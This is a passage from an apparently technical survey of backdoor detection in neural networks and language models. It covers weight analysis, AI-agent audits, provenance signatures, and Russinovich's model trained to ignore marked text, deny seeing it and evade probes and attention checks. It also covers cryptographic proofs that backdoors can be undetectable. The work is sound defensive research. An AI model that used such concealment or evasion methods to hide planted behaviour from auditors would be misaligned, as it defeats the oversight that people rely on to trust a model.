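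The method can also help with the first step of Microsoft's scanner. When the researchers scored the 512 texts that the Harry Potter model had generated with no prompt, the only relevant one ranked second.

Each audit requires fine-tuning a full copy of the model, but scoring a prompt afterwards is quick because neither model has to write an answer. The experiments took tens of GPU-hours in total, on suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method works much better when the starting model is closely related to the suspect. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate two tampered Qwen models, the scores for prompts with the trigger fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. In one case, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

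Unlike functional attribution, this method has been tested on models prepared to evade it, though only on variants of the Harry Potter model. The planted behaviour in those variants worked less often. It also appeared in 2% to 13% of cases where it should not have, which would make it easier to notice in ordinary use.

An attacker also cannot easily practise against the finished test, because the copy does not exist until the defender trains it on the suspect. Repeating that training after every small adjustment to the suspect would take an enormous amount of computation, so the researchers tested an approximation that needs less. A better approximation might damage the planted behaviour less. According to the plain-language account, the finding needs far more results, especially from other teams' models.

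## What do the weights give away, and how much does a trusted original help?

In weight analysis, the defender examines the suspect model's parameters without running the model. The defender calculates statistics from the parameters and checks whether they look more like those of clean models or tampered ones.

### From one suspicious row to hundreds of statistics

One of the simplest versions looks at the last layer of an image classifier. That layer has a row of weights for each label. To score a label, the network multiplies the features it has found in the picture by the weights in that row and adds up the results. A trigger that works on any picture has to push very different pictures towards the same label, so that label's row tends to collect unusually large positive weights. A TrojAI team from the University of California, San Diego, adds up each row and looks for an outlier with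 Dixon's Q-test:

> Q = (largest sum − second largest) / (largest sum − smallest)

Suppose a classifier has five labels whose row sums are 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 4.7. Then Q is 2.4/2.8, or about 0.86. For five values, statisticians usually treat anything above 0.71 as an outlier, so the last label is suspicious. Row sums vary naturally between architectures, so a defender gets a better threshold by checking many clean and tampered models first.

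Most methods, like the Meta Classifier that Yan and colleagues tested, calculate many statistics for each layer and learn which of these statistics matter from models known to be clean or tampered with. Many teams include the singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.

The order of the neurons, the units that make up a layer, complicates the comparison. Swapping two neurons along with their connections moves many weights to new places in the file without changing the model's behaviour. One TrojAI team sorted each layer's weights by size to deal with this. For models trained from random starting weights, sorting raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on road signs. Most TrojAI models started from public pre-trained weights, so their neurons were already in matching order, and sorting mainly threw away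 information. In one image round, it lowered AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture.

### What TrojAI found

Reese and colleagues report results for one such detector in seven rounds. Each running time covers all the models in a round.

| Round | Task of the models | AUROC | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | Locating objects in pictures | 0.75 | 34 hours |
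| 14 | Acting in a simple game | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Answering questions about text | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| 16 | Acting in a simple game | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 9 minutes |

The detector was much faster than a trigger search, except in round 13, where it calculated singular values for many layers. But its results were uneven even within one type of task. It was almost perfect in two malware rounds and mediocre in the third. It also sometimes gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

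Detection accuracy fell as models grew, even when the dataset and the type of trigger stayed the same. Reese and colleagues suggest that a small network working on a hard task needs nearly all its weights for that task, so a planted behaviour has to disturb them noticeably, whereas a large network has spare capacity, so many tiny changes can add up to a working behaviour. They treat this result with caution because larger models also produce more statistics, so a classifier needs more examples to learn from. They conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when reference models are available, and that the signs of tampering become statistically insignificant in large, complex models.

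Later work on language models fits this pattern. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without replacing the model. Their classifier used 20 statistics per adapter and separated clean from tampered ones with 100% accuracy on three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Adapters are a favourable case because they contain only the changes to the original model, so the defender doesn't need to subtract the original weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that the classifier needed 400 clean and 100 tampered adapters for each model family. It also cites a study of adapters in which AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and thresholds did not carry over between models.

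Even an accurate weight classifier gives the defender only a score, without a trigger that she could test.

### AI agents as auditors of weights

An AI agent can examine a model's weights without a fixed list of statistics, choosing its own calculations and following up anything that looks odd. The largest test of this comes from Microsoft, in *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted a short command in a model by changing fewer than ten neurons, which left its benchmark results close to normal, and then tried to detect their own edits.

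Two agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audited 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. Each agent had up to two hours per model and could read the weights and run the model. It had no original to compare with and no hint about the trigger, the command or where the edit was. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The last column below also includes four audits that failed to finish.

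| Agent | Models | Called tampered | Called clean | No verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

When Astra flagged a model as edited, it was almost always right (83 of 84 cases). But it never called any model clean, so a company that required a clean verdict before using a model would have had to reject all 103 unedited ones. Opus 5.5 nearly always reached a verdict, and it wrongly cleared 47 edited models.

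A "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it was only 2.3 times as common among unedited models as among edited ones. Astra's failure to reach a verdict was 3.6 times as common among unedited models, so in this experiment it was better evidence that a model was clean than a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5.

In an earlier, exploratory audit, one session of Claude Opus 5 found every edited neuron in a model, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of the edited locations. Another session, given the same instructions and an unedited model, mistook an ordinary feature for tampering.

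### A detector for one kind of edit

Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that uses five fixed measurements of a single layer. Two came from an AI's analysis of the edited models and show whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small compared with others in the layer. They based the other three on their knowledge of how the edit is made. They trained a classifier on 151 of the models and tested it on the remaining 35 edited and 31 clean ones.

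| Measurements | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two suggested by an AI | 0.87 | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| The three based on the edit | 0.97 | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 0.98 | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The full detector caught 32 of the 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. Even a rate of 9.7% would be a serious problem in a repository where tampering is rare.

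These results provide little evidence about other kinds of edit. All the edited models came from applying one method to three base models, with 19 versions for each combination of base model and trigger type, so the random split put close relatives of the test models into the training set. The clean set contained only one unedited copy of each base model, so part of the detector's score might have come from recognising the base models rather than the edit. And a behaviour planted through ordinary training might not be concentrated in a few neurons in the one layer the detector reads. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector on only one family of edits.

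### Subtracting the original

Neither the agents nor the five-measurement detector used the original weights. Zeng and colleagues recommend that repositories and vendors compare each model with its declared base, the model its supplier says it came from. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says reliable detection requires this comparison. That is plausible for such a concentrated edit, but the study did not measure how much the comparison would improve on its other detectors.

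If a supplier claims that a file is an exact copy of a public model, an auditor can easily check by comparing its weights with the original's. A single changed weight shows that the claim is false. The comparison also shows where the change is, so the auditor can concentrate on a few neurons instead of billions of parameters.

However, many downloaded models are fine-tuned or compressed versions of the original, so almost every weight has changed for legitimate reasons. Microsoft's advice relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, whereas edits like those in the study change a few groups of weights a lot. The advice would not help much if someone planted the behaviour during fine-tuning, because the changes would be spread out like those of any other fine-tune.

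TrojAI includes a direct test of how much a reference model helps. One team ran the same classifier on the raw weights and on the weights after subtracting those of a reference model. The table gives AUROC for both, and the best result from any other detector in the round.

| Round and task | Without a reference | With a reference | Best other detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, locating objects | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
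| 11, recognising images | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, locating objects | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, acting in a game | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, answering questions | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, acting in a game | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The reference helped noticeably in two rounds, slightly in one, and not at all in the other three. In round 13 the classifier performed close to chance with or without the reference, even though another detector did well. Subtracting the reference removes what the two models have in common, but the classifier still has to separate the planted behaviour from everything else the fine-tuning changed.

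### Separating tampering from ordinary fine-tuning

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows how much ordinary fine-tuning can obscure the comparison with a trusted original. Its statistic measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token in the vocabulary, assuming that a model trained to respond to a trigger will react unusually to the trigger's tokens. The raw measurement is nearly useless. When two clean models had been fine-tuned separately from the same original, their rankings of all the tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what the statistic picked up came from the original model rather than from what either copy had learned.

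The remedy is to compare the suspect with several clean fine-tunes as well as the original. For each token k, the defender calculates:

> z(k) = (suspect's score for k − average clean score for k) / standard deviation of the clean scores for k

Suppose one token scores 10 in the suspect, and clean fine-tunes give it an average of 9 with a standard deviation of 2. Its z-score is 0.5. Another token scores 3, but its clean average is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its z-score is 8. The second token is more suspicious, although its raw score is much lower. Without this step, the method recovered no triggers from ordinary tampered models. Five clean fine-tunes and one further reference model were enough, and they did not have to come from the suspect's own task.

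The clean fine-tunes need to be comparable in scale. When their training settings differed from the suspect's, the method wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models. Rescaling each model's overall change to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every tampered model.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* describes a similar comparison in which a language model makes the final judgement. The suspects were fine-tuned versions of a 270-million-parameter model that writes code. The planted behaviour made the code send web requests to the wrong address. A script compared each suspect with the trusted original and produced a one-page list of the tokens most affected by the difference. GPT-6 Astra read that list and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

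Astra flagged 40 of 47 tampered models and correctly described the behaviour in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). To catch a tampered model, Astra had to notice that it was replacing the last part of a web address, which nobody had asked for. The size of the change did not reveal the behaviour. On one tampered model's page, the revealing row had a score of 9.9, while the top rows for clean models scored between 5.8 and 14.2. When the description said that the replacement was intended, Astra flagged only one of the 47.

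The method was much less reliable for other behaviours. Astra found 11 of 16 models that redirected requests to a look-alike address and 6 of 15 that added an extra request, but none of the 12 that changed a single character. It also missed all 48 tampered LoRA adapters, because they didn't change the layer from which the script took its most useful table. A simple set of rules applied to the same page did almost as well as Astra on the main test, and the difference was not statistically significant.

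Running the model was more effective. Another script gave the original and the suspect the same six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that were at least twice as likely in the suspect as in the original. No task contained the trigger, but the tampered models still gave the wrong address a higher probability than the original did. From this list, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. A trusted original can therefore be more useful for comparing outputs than for comparing weights, at least when nobody has tried to hide the leak. None of these models came from an adaptive attacker.

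### Why a small change in weights can matter

The effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size, so a small difference from the trusted original doesn't show that a model is safe. Suppose a neuron adds up 4,000 inputs, each either 1 or −1 and each multiplied by a weight. Now suppose every weight changes by 0.001, up or down. If the signs of the changes are unrelated to the signs of the inputs, most of the effects cancel and the neuron's output typically moves by about 0.06. If each change has the same sign as its input, the effects all add up and the output for those inputs moves by 4, more than 60 times as far, even though the weights changed by the same amount.

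Ordinary fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour with tiny changes to its weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a clean fine-tune typically changed the early layers by 0.06% to 0.11% of their overall size. The edits by Zeng and colleagues were small in a different way, because they left nearly all the weights unchanged.

### Signed records of where a model came from

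A comparison is useful only if the defender has the right original. Zeng and colleagues suggest signed records, which can list a model's origin, its relationship to earlier versions and any later fine-tuning. Existing systems include AIBOM and C2PA. C2PA began as a way to authenticate photos and other media, and now also covers models and training data.

The developer runs the model file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The recipient recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If anyone has changed even one weight since the signing, the fingerprints will not match. This would expose an edit made on a download site or in the recipient's own storage, provided the recipient repeats the check after delivery.

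A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but not that the model is safe. The signature will still be valid if an insider tampered with the weights before the developer signed them, or if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Comparing weights has the same problem, because if the trusted original already contains the planted behaviour, subtracting it removes the evidence. Similarly, Shenoy and colleagues' add-on worked less well when the behaviour was already in the model they started from.

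A signed history is still useful to someone reviewing a fine-tuned model, because it identifies the file to subtract and can describe what the fine-tuning was meant to change. Astra's verdicts depended heavily on that description, so a false one could make a planted behaviour look intended, even with a valid signature.

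## Does hiding from one test expose the behaviour to another?

Each kind of test described so far can fail against a model built to evade it. Running several tests would help most if hiding from one made another's result more abnormal, because an attacker could then never evade them all. It would still help if hiding from one test left the others unaffected. To find out which happens, researchers must run different kinds of test on the same tampered models.

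*What the Model Cannot See*, by Microsoft's Mark Russinovich (2026), provides the most direct evidence. It covers models from six families, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters.

### A model that skips marked text

Two markers trigger the planted behaviour, which makes a model act as if any text between them were missing. The model leaves that text out of summaries, skips it when repeating a document, and denies that it is there.

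This matters most when a company uses a model to screen code, contracts or logs so that nobody has to read them, because "nothing to report" is a normal answer in those jobs. In one trial, Russinovich put a security flaw in the marked part of each of 18 code files. A clean 80-billion-parameter model flagged all 18, while the tampered version flagged 44%.

Some of those 44% were probably guesses. Russinovich also ran the clean model with a hard block that stopped any information from leaving the marked passage, and it flagged 44% too, sometimes by guessing from the surrounding code. This makes the blocked model a useful baseline for measuring leaks. For example, when asked whether a document mentioned something that appeared only in the marked text, the blocked model said yes 35% of the time, so one tampered model's 30% doesn't by itself show a leak.

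An AI judge checked 1,124 answers from each family for signs that the model had used the marked text. The best-hidden versions used that text no more than the blocked models did, within the margin of error. The judge has a false-positive rate of 3% to 4%, so it could have missed a smaller amount of use. On documents without markers, the tampered models behaved almost exactly as the originals did, so an auditor who reads answers without knowing the markers would probably find nothing.

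An auditor who knows the markers can easily find the behaviour by putting eight facts between them and asking about each one. A clean model answers all eight questions, and a tampered one answers none. But the facts need to be in the kind of document on which the model learned the behaviour. A 4-billion-parameter model that had learned it on news articles still flagged 72% of the marked flaws in code, compared with 89% for the original model.

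### Probes for the hidden content

Simpler versions of the tampered models ignored marked text in most tasks, but their activations still encoded its content. Russinovich trained probes to identify which of 40 possible values the marked passage contained, using activations from the point where the model begins its answer. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The probes were right 57% of the time on one simpler version and 79% on another, even though the models denied seeing the text.

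These versions did not pass every output check either. When asked to find a fact inside a marked passage, one set of simpler models succeeded 74%, 46%, 23% and 0% of the time, depending on the family.

In the better-hidden versions, probe accuracy at the last layer fell to between 0.022 and 0.045. Probes on earlier layers still found a weak trace in some families, with accuracy of about 0.07 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.2 in two Qwen models. OLMo-32B needed no extra hiding because probe accuracy was already at chance on its simpler version.

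However, a probe score at chance is still abnormal, because a clean model reads the passage and probes on it are right almost every time. In the better-hidden versions, the probe no longer finds content that the model denies seeing, but an auditor who compared the score with a clean model's would still see a very large difference.

### How much attention the marked text receives

The next test measures how much the text after the marked passage draws on it. Attention varies a lot between documents, so the test divides by the attention paid to ordinary text nearby:

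> attention ratio = attention to the marked passage / attention to an equally long stretch just before it

Suppose a marked passage has 20 tokens. If later tokens give it 3% of their attention and the 20 tokens before it 2%, the ratio is 1.5. If they give the marked passage only 0.5%, the ratio is 0.25. Russinovich calculated this ratio for each layer and averaged the results. The table shows the better-hidden versions.

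| Model | Probe accuracy (chance is 0.025) | Attention ratio, tampered | Attention ratio, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.027 | 0.42 | 1.97 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.026 | 0.00024 | 1.59 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.022 | 0.17 | 1.60 |
| OLMo-32B | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Coder-80B | 0.045 | 0.00020 | 1.63 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.027 | 0.43 | 1.69 |

All six ratios were far below those of the clean originals, by a factor of about 4 in gpt-oss-120B and about 8,000 in Qwen3-Coder-80B. In further tests on Gemma-3-4B, the ratio stayed low with more ordinary-looking markers, in longer documents and after the model was compressed. Russinovich trained the four largest models only once each, so it is unclear how much their ratios would vary between runs.

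The attention ratio also missed a model that probes detected. The simpler version of Gemma-4-31B had a ratio of 1.01, within the range for clean models across the six families (0.76 to 1.97). An auditor who had the clean Gemma-4-31B might have noticed the drop from 1.60, but one without a reference model would have had no reason to suspect the model. In the version that reduced the probes to chance level, the ratio fell to 0.17, so in this family hiding from one test did make the other reading much more abnormal.

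### Is the conflict real?

Two tests really conflict only if no possible model could have the planted behaviour and pass both. The eight questions about marked facts create such a conflict, because a model cannot ignore the marked text and also answer questions about it.

Hiding from the probes is much less certain to expose a model to the attention test. The better-hidden models kept the content away from the probes by drawing less on the marked passage, which is almost exactly what the attention ratio measures. The low ratio may therefore result from this particular way of hiding. Attention weights measure how much one token draws on another, but not what information passes between them. The definitions allow a model to give the marked passage normal weight while taking nothing useful from it. Russinovich expects that a test of what information the attention carries would still detect such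 a model.

Low attention to a text does not prove that a model didn't read it, either, because some models, including Qwen3.5-4B, also pass information along in a running memory. On one retrieval test, the simpler version of Qwen3.5-4B still found 46% of the marked facts, although its ratio was 0.29, compared with 2.75 for the original.

Another version of Gemma-3-4B learned to answer as if the marked text were missing, but without the extra hiding. Its attention ratio was 1.90, and probes recovered the content every time. Both results were almost the same as in the clean model, so neither would look suspicious on its own. The probe result is evidence of tampering only when the model answers as if the text were missing, and an auditor who has seen such an answer has already found the behaviour.

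### Three failed attempts

Russinovich also tried three methods of making Gemma-3-4B ignore marked text while keeping probes at chance and the attention ratio normal. No method achieved all three results at once.

One attempt destroyed the planted behaviour along with the model's general abilities, and probes still recovered the content about 30% of the time. It also lowered the attention ratio to between 0.03 and 0.08. This was worse for the attacker on every measure than the version in the table, so it is weak evidence of what attackers could achieve.

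A second attempt produced a ratio of 7.31, far above normal, and the model found every marked fact. The third attempt reached a normal ratio of 1.20, but the model found 97% of the marked facts, so hardly any of the planted behaviour remained. During training, the behaviour weakened as the attention reading approached normal. When Russinovich repeated this attempt on Qwen3.5-4B, the ratio was 1.04 and the model found 71% of the marked facts, so some of the behaviour survived, although probes could read the content almost perfectly.

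Three failed attempts are weak evidence of a fundamental trade-off. Even if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all three would fail one time in eight. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on one detector also did poorly, but they worked out why and designed a better one. Russinovich does not claim the trade-off is fundamental and leaves open whether a better attempt would succeed.

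The evasion experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* shows how an optimiser can stop short of the best possible result. In one version of the Harry Potter model, the behaviour appeared in 44% of the cases where it should have and 13% of those where it should not, and the group of prompts that revealed it ranked 14th. In another version, the figures were 48% and 8%, and the group ranked 31st. The second version worked better and was also harder to detect, so the first cannot have been the best possible, and the second may not have been either. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

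### What if the auditor does not know the markers?

Both the probe and the attention ratio require the auditor to know where the marked passage is. If she knows the markers, she can usually detect the behaviour with eight questions and doesn't need either test. The internal tests can still help explain what the model is doing, or confirm a suspicion when the questions give mixed results.

The attention ratio can also pick out the true markers from a list of candidates. Russinovich scored 192 candidate pairs of markers on several tampered models, and the true pair had the lowest ratio every time. In one model, the true pair scored 0.395, while the next lowest candidate scored 1.43 and the median was 2.00. The same markers scored 1.74 on the clean model, so the markers themselves were not unusual.

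A search that started without the true markers on its list never found them. The ratio hardly changed until a candidate was already close to the real pair, so the search had almost nothing to guide it. Yan and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for triggers in heavily trained classifiers. Even if hiding from probes always lowered attention, an auditor would see the drop only if she tried the right markers.

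### Do other studies agree?

In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) ran two kinds of probe on five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models had learned to take a short secret from the prompt and hide it in ordinary-looking text. A linear probe and a probe built from a small neural network each flagged four of the five models, but they missed different ones, so together they caught all five.

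That advantage disappeared when Westphal and colleagues prepared new versions to evade the linear probe. Neither probe flagged any of the five new versions, although the preparation had not targeted the neural-network probe. The behaviour had not weakened, as the exact secret could be recovered from 58–79% of outputs, up from 38–62%, probably in part because the models had received more training. Their average scores on ordinary benchmarks were 1 to 8 points below those of the untampered models.

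Two probes for the same information in the same activations are similar tests, so it is not surprising that they failed together. The detection rule was also cautious, flagging a model only if every layer tested looked suspicious. A rule that required fewer suspicious layers might have caught some of the new versions, though with more false alarms.

Both probes flagged all five models again when Westphal and colleagues switched to prompts with a fixed sentence structure, in which only the topic words varied. The new versions had mixed the secret with incidental choices of wording, and the fixed sentences left much less room for that. A defender may therefore be able to recover a lost signal by changing the inputs, without another kind of detector. An attacker who expected those inputs could presumably prepare for them.

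Functional attribution, the method of Keenan and colleagues, still worked on a model designed to hide its planted behaviour from an activation detector. But it had already scored perfectly on a similar model without the hiding, so the result does not show that this kind of hiding makes a model easier to catch by other methods.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. They tested ten ways of planting behaviours in image classifiers and measured the traces each left in the picture, the activations and the weights. Their main analysis covers 76 tampered models and uses rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures rank the models in the same order, −1 means the opposite order, and 0 means no relation. If reducing the traces in one place generally increased them in another, the correlations would be strongly negative.

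| Where the traces are | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Picture and activations | −0.09 |
| Picture and weights | −0.28 |
| Activations and weights | +0.42 |

The only sign that hiding a behaviour from one test exposes it to another is a weak negative correlation between changes to the picture and traces in the weights. Models with small traces in their activations also tended to have small traces in their weights. This was partly because some planted behaviours hardly worked and so left little trace anywhere. Several of the measurements require the trigger, so someone who received a suspect model without knowing its trigger could not repeat them.

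No method left the smallest traces in all three places. This could mean that doing so is difficult, or that few designers had tried. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that each of 12 existing methods failed against at least one defence that works on the weights. But when they designed a method to limit all three kinds of trace, none of five detectors flagged more than 25% of the 20 models in any test. Tajalli and colleagues rank that method as the most balanced of their ten, although its traces were only slightly smaller than average in the place where it did worst.

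Other results count against a general trade-off. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, report that a single concealment step weakened several detectors at once in models that retrieve documents, while the planted behaviour persisted. Three trigger searches also failed on the image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), though nobody had prepared those models to evade them.

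Comparing a model with its original gives somewhat more encouraging results. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests comparisons of weights, activations and outputs on the same five tampered models. A trainer can make each of these models match the original on prompts without the trigger, so comparing behaviour on those prompts reveals little. The best weight comparison pointed to the trigger in all five models, but it ranked the trigger just as highly in harmless control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The comparison shows what a model has learned to recognise, so the auditor still has to check whether the suspected trigger changes the model's behaviour.

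Combining signals does not by itself prevent false alarms. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, built a scanner that uses weight differences, a trigger search, activation probes and the model's outputs. The 22 models used to develop it included five tampered models and 17 clean ones. The scanner labelled four of the tampered models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A recipient who rejected models with either label would have had none left to use.

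## Could a behaviour be hidden from every test?

Experiments can only show whether the tests that someone ran detect a planted behaviour, while a mathematical proof can also cover tests that nobody has invented yet. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that no practical test can detect certain planted behaviours, though each proof has conditions that limit what it means for real models.

### What does "undetectable" mean?

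Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir gave the first of these proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. The bank has to decide whether its model came from the honest training procedure or a tampered version of it.

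Suppose a test A examines a model and either flags it or doesn't. The planted behaviour is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies:

> |P(A flags a tampered model) − P(A flags a clean model)| ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter that is roughly the length of the secret key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or the inverse of any other fixed power of n as n grows. A test that tries every key is not efficient, because a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

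If a behaviour is undetectable, every efficient test has a detection rate practically equal to its false-positive rate, and an AUROC no better than about 0.5. The definition of undetectability has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the tester's access to the model.

### A trigger that only its maker can produce

The black-box proof relies on digital signatures, like those on the records of a model's origin. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but no one can feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key, even after seeing many valid ones.

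The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, any training procedure has a tampered version that no efficient black-box test can detect. The tampered model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ, so asking more questions doesn't help.

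Reading the weights does not help a tester find the trigger either. They contain the public key, which is enough to check a signature but not to make one. However, she may notice that the model contains machinery for checking signatures, which the construction does not hide. That could give her good reason to reject the model even if she never sees it misbehave.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar result for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. No efficient search can bring out the behaviour without the key, even with white-box access, but someone who reads the weights might still detect the construction. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) implements the signature idea for image classifiers. It reports considerable extra computation, and the guarantee holds only if the examiner is limited to black-box access. The same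 idea also has honest uses, such as watermarking a model to prove who owns it.

A little further training can leave a planted behaviour completely intact. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that every neural network has a version of similar size that gives the same answers and whose weights do not change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. A recipient who noticed that training had no effect would presumably become suspicious, so this method is better at preventing the behaviour's removal than at keeping the attacker from being discovered.

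### Can the weights hide it too?

The white-box theorem is much stronger, but it covers a narrow class of models. These are networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are chosen at random, and training adjusts only the output layer. This method, called Random Fourier Features, was once a popular shortcut for learning complicated patterns.

The attacker follows the procedure on the honest training data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers contain a pattern that someone with the key can use, but they look random to everyone else. Telling them apart from truly random numbers is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers believe that these problems are infeasible even for quantum computers. Any efficient test that detected the tampering, whether a weight statistic, a trained classifier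 or an AI agent, could be used to solve one of them.

A second version covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of the many variables in noisy data.

The trigger is easier to copy in the white-box construction than in the one based on signatures, because anyone who sees a single triggered input can learn to trigger the behaviour on others. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that fool the model at least as well as those made with the key, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

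Their own theorem, from July 2026, covers networks with many layers and gives the key-holder a large advantage. The planted behaviour is also different. For any input, the maker can find a different input to which the model gives almost the same output, although it would normally tell the two apart. The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer compresses the input using random weights that training never changes.
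- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Let the first layer turn n numbers into m. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the theorem bounds every test as follows:

> detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ √(m/n)

If the first layer turns 10,000 numbers into 100, the bound is 0.1. This bound holds even for a test with unlimited computing power, whereas the 2022 theorems cover only efficient tests. But the guarantee is weaker in one respect, because a difference of up to 10 percentage points is not negligible.

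The maker's advantage grows with 2 to the power n/m, which is 2¹⁰⁰ in this example, ignoring some much smaller factors. Honestly trained models of this kind also contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, so tampering doesn't create the weakness but only lets the maker know where to find these pairs. That helps explain why even an unlimited test has so little to detect.

### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

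The lattice assumption drew new scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic released four papers of results found by an internal version of its model Claude. One describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, which follow extra algebraic rules and underlie the main new encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, reports that the papers contain no improved attack on unstructured lattices and strengthen the theory behind them. The 2022 white-box theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, without the extra structure, so no published attack undermines its assumption.

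Even the attack on structured lattices is far from practical. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against the lowest security levels of the new standards. The theorem based on signatures does not need lattices, because it works with any secure signature scheme.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted another well-known assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. The undetectability theorems don't depend on the hypothesis, because what they need is problems that no polynomial-time algorithm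 can solve. An algorithm can be faster than exponential but still slower than any polynomial.

CIRG assessed only lattice cryptography, so its conclusions do not extend to the sparse PCA assumption behind the ReLU version.

### A game between attacker and defender

Detection should be easier for a monitor that sees the trigger in use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation as a game. Both players know the class F of functions the model could compute, and each function outputs 0 or 1.

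1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a tampered function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 50%, and has to work out which.

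The trigger must be random. Suppose each function in the class has one special input. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could start with a function whose special input was x*, then tamper with it by moving the special input elsewhere. The defender would then see an ordinary function with an ordinary input and could only guess.

With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible combination, and it measures how flexible the class is. For classes with a large VC dimension, the result is:

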